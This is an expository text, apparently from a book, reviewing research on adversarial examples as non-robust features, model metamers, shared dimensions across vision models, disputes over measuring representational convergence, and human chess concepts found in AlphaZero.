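Networks depend on features that nobody thought to look for, even when they learn from everyday photographs that people took and labelled. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the misclassifications arise because networks respond to patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws in the networks, due for instance to chance patterns in too small a training set.

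### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as a function that gives every image x a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish

Useful features: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Robustly useful features: E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

E stands for the average over all images, and δ for any alteration small enough to be allowed.

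In an invented set of pictures, half show dogs (+1) and half show cats (−1). Dogs are always 40 brightness levels lighter than their background, and cats are 40 levels darker. The dog pictures also contain a faint checkerboard, with pixels alternately one level too bright and one level too dark, and the cat pictures contain the same pattern with the bright and dark squares exchanged. Both features predict the label perfectly, so y·f(x), the label multiplied by the feature's value, is 1 for each. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to two levels, the contrast with the background can fall only from 40 to 36, which lowers y·f(x) to 0.9. The same attacker can reverse the checkerboard completely, which lowers its y·f(x) to −1, so the checkerboard is useful but not robust. People would go by the contrast, but training a network only to get the labels right does not favor the contrast over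 the checkerboard.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, to test whether real photographs contain such patterns. They trained an ordinary network on it, then altered each training photograph slightly so that this network would assign it to the next class in the list, and relabeled it as that class. Photographs of deer were now labeled "dog" and photographs of dogs "frog", though to a person they still looked like deer and dogs. They trained a new network on only these relabeled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They also ran a version in which they chose the new class at random, and repeated both versions with nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

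| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups, so a network that always predicted "dog" might be right more than half the time.

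The 43.7% is the most informative figure because everything a person can see in that training set would lead a network to the wrong answer. A network that learned what the labelled animals look like would call an ordinary dog a frog. The new network gave such a shifted answer for only 16.2% of the test photographs. The result reversed when the alterations came from an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on altered images with their correct labels. A new network trained on that set was right 5.8% of the time and gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time.

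Since the test photographs were unaltered, the new network could succeed only if the patterns it had learned also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs and frogs. This suggests that the patterns lie in the data and are not just quirks of the first network. It would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled set, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the set.

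### Leaks, bugs and shortcuts

The alterations might also contain faint traces of things people can see. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a simple classifier on robust features only. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the set with random labels, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. With the set with shifted labels it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% probably comes mainly from non-robust features.

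*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, had it relabel the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on ordinary photographs. Wallace's explanation is that a trained network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that this information must consist of features that work on ordinary photographs. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog, and the next network can learn the association from this mistake. That is a good reply, but people can see a green background,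 so accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough to show that the features are invisible to people. The evidence for that comes from the shifted labels and Goh's test.

Some adversarial examples are quirks of one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered photographs so that they fooled one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These alterations carried over to a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the usual kind. A new network trained on these photographs with shifted labels classified only 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2% for the usual kind. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The result also supports their view that alterations carry over between networks when they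 contain patterns a network can learn from.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a real feature should be useful for more than one way of learning. They built one training set from the robust features of CIFAR-10 and another from the non-robust ones, then trained networks on each with labels and with three methods that use none, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with the original photographs. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a way of learning. This limits how widely networks share them, but they are still real features of the photographs, and whether a network uses them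 is contingent on its training.

### What the invisible patterns might be

Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they seem. Other patterns may be artefacts of the data set with no such connection.

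Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples may arise mainly because networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. InceptionV1 does this when it spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The features' directions then overlap, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the direction for dogs overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An alteration that activates each of these by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the dog feature 50 times, or 1 in total, which might be as much as a real dog would add. The alteration looks like noise to a person because the 50 features are unrelated to one another. On this account, a network can learn from mislabelled images because the noise is a mixture of useful features, so the explanation does not require a separate feature that people cannot see.

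Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. More superposition made these networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they measured superposition indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the classifier's activations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

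The two explanations are compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to pack. When the researchers chose in advance which features of an artificial dataset were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps Nakkiran's distinction between adversarial examples that use non-robust features and those that come from bugs in one particular set of weights. There is thus stronger evidence that useful patterns people overlook exist than there is for any account of what those patterns are.

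### Noise that a network treats as a dog

Networks can also ignore differences that people notice. The six-pixel edge neuron from the first section outputs 21 for a patch with a column of 9s on the left and a column of 2s on the right. It also outputs 21 for a patch that looks like a jumble, with 12, 0, 15 on the left and 0, 6, 0 on the right. Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as some mixtures of coloured light, and these two patches are metamers for the neuron.

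Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made such images for whole layers. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at a chosen layer. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they started from random noise and gradually changed its pixels until the image produced nearly the same activations. Activations that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if it received that label and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of randomly paired training images matched each other.

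The experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and chair. In each experiment, about 20 people saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People did well with metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell with metamers from later layers and was close to chance for the last layers of all ten standard networks. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. People also could not make out the words in late-layer metamers from networks that recognise speech.

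Three of these networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. A network can therefore score well on predictions like those of Raugel and colleagues even when it treats noise and a bear as the same thing.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Across 219 layers of various vision networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers as other networks did. Much of what makes a network differ from people therefore also makes it differ from other networks. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though people never recognised late-layer metamers as well as they recognised natural images.

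*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers matched to a single network's late layers are unrecognisable, but reports that those matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable. We would expect this if the networks are insensitive to different features, because the image must then preserve every feature that any of them responds to.

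People may have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test this by making metamers for an individual brain, because the method requires full access to the brain's activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such peculiarities, since changes to training and architecture made them much weaker in networks.

### Shared, human-like and fundamental

The mislabelled photographs are evidence that networks share features people do not use, but such features cannot fully explain the metamers. Suppose a network sorted the invented cats and dogs by the checkerboard alone. Noise with the dogs' checkerboard would then be a metamer of a dog picture for that network. No person would recognise it as a dog, but any other network that used the checkerboard would. Other networks mostly fail to recognise real late-layer metamers, which is evidence that these metamers reflect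 invariances that largely belong to one network.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it to match an ordinary network's activations in its second-to-last layer, much as Feather and colleagues later did. A new network trained on the resulting images reached 45.6% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Such images can therefore contain features that another network can learn, even if networks already trained on photographs would not recognise the images. Perhaps those networks also respond to the remaining noise, which a new network can learn to ignore.

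Networks may therefore share features that people lack. Features that recur across vision models are often easier for people to interpret, but non-robust features are an exception. A feature can also be shared without being fundamental. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 90.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, only a few percentage points below the standard network, although its training discourages it from using non-robust features. People also recognise such photographs without them. If a learner with this accuracy counts as competent, non-robust features are not fundamental for learners that sort such photographs, no matter how many standard networks share them.

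Features that networks share with people, such as dog detectors, need not be fundamental either. People may also lack a feature that is fundamental for a class of learners that doesn't include them. The novel concepts that researchers have found in a chess network might be an example, if every player of its strength needed them.

If aliens built a network and trained it with labels on our photographs, it might well learn the same faint patterns as our networks, since networks with quite different architectures do. The alien network and ours would then share features that neither we nor the aliens could see, and a network trained on photographs of the aliens' own planet might lack those features.

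## Comparisons of existing models

Researchers have no alien network to study, but they can compare hundreds of published vision models that differ in design, task and training images. A feature that recurs across very different models is unlikely to depend on the ways they differ. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) looks for such features in 162 models. The set includes 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models with less common designs. Some learned from labelled images, some from images alone and some from images with captions.

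### Fifty dimensions from each model

The neurons of two models have no common order, so Mahner and colleagues started from similarities between photographs, which exist for every model. They used 22,248 photographs from a database called THINGS, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer and calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs:

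S(i, j) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here zᵢ is the list of activations for photograph i, ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the distance between the lists for photographs i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 when the activations are identical and near 0 when they are very different.

They then summarised each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Every photograph gets a loading on each dimension, and no loading may be negative. To recover the similarity of two photographs, one multiplies their loadings on each dimension and adds up the products. An invented example with two dimensions shows how this works:

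| Photograph | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 |
| Toy dog on wheels | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The toy has a similarity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 to the poodle and 0.8 to the lorry, while the poodle and the lorry have a similarity of 0. Someone who looked at the photographs with high loadings on each dimension might call the first dimension "dogs" and the second "vehicles".

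The ban on negative loadings deals with the problem of the rotated discs. Without it, one could rotate the two dimensions by any angle without changing any similarity. Under the ban, any rotation would make a loading of the poodle or the lorry negative, so only the order of the dimensions is undetermined. But the researchers impose this rule, and the networks may compute with different features. Mahner and colleagues note that their method cannot recover features that a network stores in superposition, such as InceptionV1's car feature.

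To test whether a dimension recurs in another model, they compared the two dimensions' lists of 22,248 loadings. Their measure, the squared cosine, is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive loading on both. They paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of the other to maximize total agreement. This test is strict because, if one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for birds and mammals, only one of those two can be paired with the animal dimension.

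Lists without negative numbers nearly always overlap a little, so the scores also need a null baseline. Mahner and colleagues shuffled one model's photographs 1,000 times, re-paired the dimensions each time, and recorded the score a that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then replaced the actual score s with (s − a)/(1 − a), or with 0 if s was below a. For example, if s is 0.65 and a is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. A dimension's universality score is the average of its corrected scores over the other 161 models.

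### Shared concepts and private details

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Summarising the same model again from a different random start typically gives an agreement of only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached about 64% of the score one could reasonably hope for. Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

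People recruited online then judged 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, they saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings and said whether these had an object or concept in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. Raters recognised no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had an object or concept in common, with or without a similar appearance. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of sharing, so the few interpretable dimensions among the least shared were mostly about appearance.

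In the late layers of these models, concepts recur across models, while the dimensions peculiar to one model concern appearance or nothing that people can name. This is surprising because in the experiments with copied layers, early features were general and late ones were specific to a task, which might suggest that colours and textures would recur everywhere and concepts would differ from model to model. A plausible explanation is that most of the models have to tell objects apart, and a late layer can do this well without keeping colour and texture in any particular form. The two results are compatible because a late layer can contain widely shared dimensions and still be a poor basis for a new task. At three earlier depths, the more widely shared dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them were about concepts.

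A measure that does not depend on raters supports the same conclusion. A dimension for zebras should have similar loadings for all 12 photographs of zebras, whereas a dimension for stripes would also respond to a striped deckchair, and its loadings would vary with the angle of the photograph. About 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object in the most shared tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least shared tenth. The rest was among photographs of the same kind.

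Neither measure shows which property of the photographs a dimension responds to. In the invented set of dogs and cats from the previous section, a dimension that responded only to the faint checkerboard would have its highest loadings on dogs, so raters would call it a concept. Nearly all of its variation would also be between kinds of animal. Some of the shared concepts in these models may therefore depend partly on patterns that people cannot see.

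A model's private dimensions are also more than noise, since they contribute about as much to how it arranges photographs as the dimensions it shares with other models. Mahner and colleagues left out one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities between photographs. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely the dimension was shared.

### Architecture, task and training images

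Averaging each model's 50 scores allows comparisons between models that differ in only one respect. Neither larger models nor more accurate ones had higher averages. This is some evidence against the argument that greater capacity makes networks more alike, although a score for matching dimensions may miss other kinds of agreement.

Among 64 models that had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, differences between the four types of architecture were not statistically significant. Architecture could still have a moderate effect, because the confidence interval for the share of variation it explains extends to 29%.

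Task had a clearer effect. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most in common with other models, followed by networks for tasks about three-dimensional structure, then geometric tasks, then tasks about the flat image. A network that removed noise from pictures came last. All the groups had low average scores, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. The researchers attribute the low scores to the tasks' narrow training data.

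The choice of training images made little difference as long as they were varied. Models trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes scored no higher than those trained on the usual 1,000. Seven CLIP models trained on different collections of web images differed less from one another than seven models picked at random. But in a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Random numbers in place of activations scored 0.030.

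Of the networks in the study, the face network comes closest to a learner from a different world, and its low score suggests that the shared dimensions depend on the world a network learns from. But the test used everyday photographs, which may have put the face network at a disadvantage, as it may have for the networks trained on satellite and cell images.

The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This is a fair summary of the choices engineers usually face, such as which well-known architecture or large photo collection to use. It is less convincing in general, because models trained on the more unusual tasks or only on images of faces had lower scores. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards "systems suited to tasks that humans find useful", so the full range of possible learners may look different.

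### Networks that differ only in their random start

The 162 models differ from one another in several ways at once. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) also examined 20 networks with the same architecture, task and training images but different random starting weights. They described each layer of a network by its principal components and tested how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each component on new images. The weighted sum is a linear probe whose target is a component from a different network instead of a label. A component scores 1 if every other network can predict it perfectly and 0 if none can predict it.

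Most of the 36,596 dimensions scored close to 0, and a minority scored close to 1. Much of what a network represents therefore depends on its random start, even when the world, the senses, the task and the architecture are fixed. Some of the low-scoring dimensions may be remnants of the starting weights that training never changed, rather than learned features. Chen and Bonner found the same division in 19 networks with different architectures and in 9 with different tasks, at every depth they examined. The most widely shared dimensions in the late layers grouped photographs by content, such as animals, food or sports.

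Chen and Bonner also compared 20 untrained networks with each other. Some dimensions were common to all of these too, because random filters pass on regularities that are already in the photographs. Agreement between networks is therefore not enough to show that they learned the same thing. Brain recordings helped to tell the difference in this case, because brain activity predicted the shared dimensions of trained networks much better than those of untrained ones. Mahner and colleagues report that untrained networks scored near the bottom of their scale, but the results are compatible because their scale compared untrained networks with trained ones.

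### Two measures of convergence

These studies examine which dimensions recur. Huh and colleagues make a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' representations become more alike as a whole as the models improve. In 2024, they gave vision models 1,024 pictures and language models the captions, then measured whether each pair of models treated the same items as similar. Agreement was higher for language models that performed better at language.

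Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, the average fraction of each item's k nearest neighbours that the two models share. They used k = 10, while the comparison of five images in the first section used k = 1.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all pairs of items into account, including distant ones. One first subtracts each neuron's average activation. For every pair of items i and j, one then multiplies their activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products, which gives Aᵢⱼ for the first network and Bᵢⱼ for the second. The score is

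CKA = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if the two tables are proportional. The two measures can disagree sharply, as in this invented example of two networks with one neuron each:

| | Spaniel | Beagle | Car | Van | Oak | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network D | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. But network C places the vehicles between the dogs and the trees, while network D places the dogs between the vehicles and the trees. With a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, about 0.25.

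### The dispute over calibration

Gröger and colleagues showed that the chance level of CKA depends on the size of the networks. Shuffling the captions so that each is paired with the wrong picture gives an average CKA of √(p_A × p_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, and p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of directions in which each network's activations vary. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if each network has 100 such directions and 0.39 if each has 400. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours considered for each item. With k = 10 and the same 1,024 items, this is about 1%, however wide the networks are.

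Depth adds to the problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the highest score that arises by chance will tend to be higher for the deeper models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items many times, took the highest score over all layers after each shuffle, and used these scores to rescale the actual highest score, as described above for the 162 models. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after the correction,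 so the models seem to agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can remove a trend in CKA. After each shuffle, the highest score tends to come from the layers that vary in the most directions, which may not be the layers where the two models agree. Suppose two small models have a highest score of 0.40 and a chance threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.33. Two large models have a highest score of 0.50, but one of their layers raises the threshold to 0.30, so their corrected score is (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.29. The large models then appear less alike than the small ones, although they actually agree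 more.

They tested this on four families of language models by correlating agreement with model size:

| Language models | Trend in CKA before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only for Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the chance threshold. When Shi and colleagues corrected the scores at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

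Their explanation also has gaps. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would avoid the problem, but this also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contain only three sizes each. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. The results also depend on how the data are prepared. For BLOOMZ, leaving out a step that limits extreme activations reversed the trends in both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours at the middle layer. These problems make the evidence for local convergence somewhat less secure than it looked after the correction by Gröger and colleagues.

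Measured agreement also depends on how local the comparison is. Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour agreement between vision and language models collapses when the test contains many more items. In a similar test by Shi and colleagues, typical agreement on ten neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance agreement fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. The raw scores fell because the test became harder, since ten neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 images but only the closest 0.06% of 16,384. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed nearly stable.

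The models therefore agree mainly on coarse groupings. This makes sense if captions leave out visual details. For example, a caption may mention a dog on a beach but not the colour of its collar or the shape of the waves. A vision model can use those details to find the closest match among a thousand beach pictures, but a language model given only the caption cannot.

### Equal outputs from different internals

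Two networks can also give the same outputs while representing their inputs differently. In the simplest case, one network stores brightness in a single neuron, which its output layer reads with a weight of 1. A second network stores brightness ten times as large and reads it with a weight of 0.1. Their outputs are identical, but a difference in brightness counts ten times as much toward the distance between activations in the second network. As with the rotated discs, more training data wouldn't favor either network.

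Training can favour one of two networks that compute the same function. Many engineers add a penalty on the squares of the weights, known as weight decay. If the brightness neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 in the first network, and 10 and 0.1 in the second, the penalties are 1² + 1² = 2 and 10² + 0.1² = 100.01, so weight decay favours the first. Shi and colleagues studied this effect in small linear networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, they agreed reliably once there were about 4,000 examples. Image classifiers were more alike than this theory suggested. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

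The training objective can have a similar effect. In another small model, Shi and colleagues proved that two methods of learning which inputs belong together produce distances that have the same order but different values. At one setting, a squared distance of 1 in the first network becomes 1.26 in the second, and a squared distance of 2 becomes 1.73. Each item would then have the same neighbours in both networks, but the exact distances would be contingent on the learning method. Gröger and colleagues reported this pattern in large models, though nobody has shown that it has the same cause there.

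Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a more radical version of the point in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose their favourites among random variations of a picture. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks with gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same pictures. The pictures looked nearly identical, but the networks worked differently inside. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Comparable changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the skull in ways that did not correspond to its parts.

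They call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network calculates what should be one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. If this also happens in large networks, two models could name the same objects equally well even though only one has a reusable concept of a face.

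That remains a hypothesis. A network trained to draw one picture of a skull never has to draw it with its mouth open, so its training doesn't reward a separate control for the mouth. Large models learn from millions of varied images, and in Park's experiments with maps of cities, learning several tasks made networks more alike. Still, the skulls show that identical behaviour, even on every possible input, is weak evidence of identical features.

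### Data from people

Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from data that people made or selected. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and chose the categories or wrote the captions. They also selected the test images. THINGS, for example, contains nameable objects, mostly in the centre of the picture, so it is well suited to revealing dimensions for such objects.

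The seven CLIP models show how this can make agreement look more impressive than it is. Their training datasets differ in name and size, but all consist of pictures and text that people put on the web. We would therefore expect similar results from the seven models even if every shared dimension were contingent on human interests. The comparison between vision and language models has the same weakness. People who write captions choose what in a picture is worth mentioning, and aliens might instead mention the temperature of each surface. Language models learn from text by people who make choices similar to those of the caption writers.

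Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a high-level visual area (the correlation was 0.74). Macaques don't learn from captions or ImageNet labels, so these dimensions cannot just be products of human labelling. But macaques have eyes much like ours, and they saw the same photographs of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models further trained to match human judgments of similarity. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other models. People and networks may both have learned the structure of the visual world, or the other models may already have reflected human choices.

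A universality score also depends on which models people have built. Suppose a dimension for animals matched at 0.8 in 12 other models trained on everyday photographs, while the remaining 149 had learned from satellite or cell images and had no similar dimension. Its score would be 12 × 0.8/161 = 0.06, about as low as that of the network trained on faces. These comparisons therefore support the claim that, among models trained on everyday photographs, some conceptual dimensions recur across designs and tasks. To learn whether concepts recur without human examples, researchers have to study networks trained on data from another source, such as the rules of a game.

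## Networks that learned chess or physics without human examples

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games. Its engineers gave it the rules, and it played against itself, at first with random moves. It therefore could not have learned human concepts from its training examples, as the vision models may have done from photographs and captions. If its network contains such concepts anyway, the game itself is a likely source.

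AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore many continuations before the program moves. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to those the search produces, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

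### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

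They used positions from human games to train a linear probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during the network's training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes for using many of them. For concepts with a range of values, they scored each probe by r² on positions not used to train it. If always guessing the average gives squared errors that add up to 100, and the probe's squared errors add up to 25, then r² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

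For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board, on the network before training, and on random numbers in place of a concept. These controls matter because some concepts need no learning. For example, a probe can count a player's pieces directly from the input, so its success is not evidence that the network learned anything.

Most concepts were hard to read out until about training step 32,000 of one million, when accuracy began to rise quickly. From step 64,000 onward, probes halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

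Probes alone don't show whether these concepts affect AlphaZero's judgment of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's estimate v from the concepts c₁, c₂ and so on:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the concepts were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights approached the relative values that beginners learn, which are 1 for a pawn, about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and a rook 0.5, a player who is a rook ahead and two pawns behind has a total of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the predicted estimate is tanh(0.3), or about 0.29.

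The weights came close to the conventional values after about 128,000 steps. In a similar analysis of broader concepts (McGrath et al., revised 2022), material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to predict the estimate after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. Kramnik noticed much the same order before he saw these results. He compared games between versions from different stages of training and found that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces, while the version from 32,000 steps judged it soundly and won all 100 of their games. The next version differed mainly in how it evaluated king safety.

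Some concepts remained hard to read out at every stage. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, which matters because these pawns can block the bishop. McGrath and colleagues note that a disproportionate number of the poorly predicted concepts involve pawns, and suspect that this is partly a result of their method. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe limited to a few activations can miss much of the relevant information.

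For threats and material, accuracy peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that no weighted sum can recover. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations down into 36 patterns without using human concepts. They could interpret some of these, such as the diagonal moves available to each side, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. Human concepts therefore describe the early part of AlphaZero's calculation better than the part closest to its choice of move.

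In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read out concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the network may just no longer need to store control of the centre once it has taken it into account. This transformer is not a version of AlphaZero, so the result is evidence about strong chess networks in general rather than self-taught ones.

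### What a probe can miss or mistake

A high probe score means that some weighted sum of activations closely matches the concept on positions from human games. The network may still represent something else that is correlated with the concept. For example, it might count the defenders near the king, and a probe could use this count to predict king safety quite well. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection wouldn't distinguish the two, but testing it on positions from AlphaZero's own games might, if in some of them the king has many defenders but is still in danger.

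The usual way to separate such possibilities is to change one and leave the other alone. McGrath and colleagues point out that this is often impossible in chess. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of the rook's reach puts the king in check and changes many other concepts too. The researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but this might produce a combination that never occurs in a real position, and the network's response to it might mean little.

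A low probe score also doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron for each square, which is active if an enemy queen stands there and can be captured. The network has all the information, but a probe limited to a few neurons will pick those for the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest.

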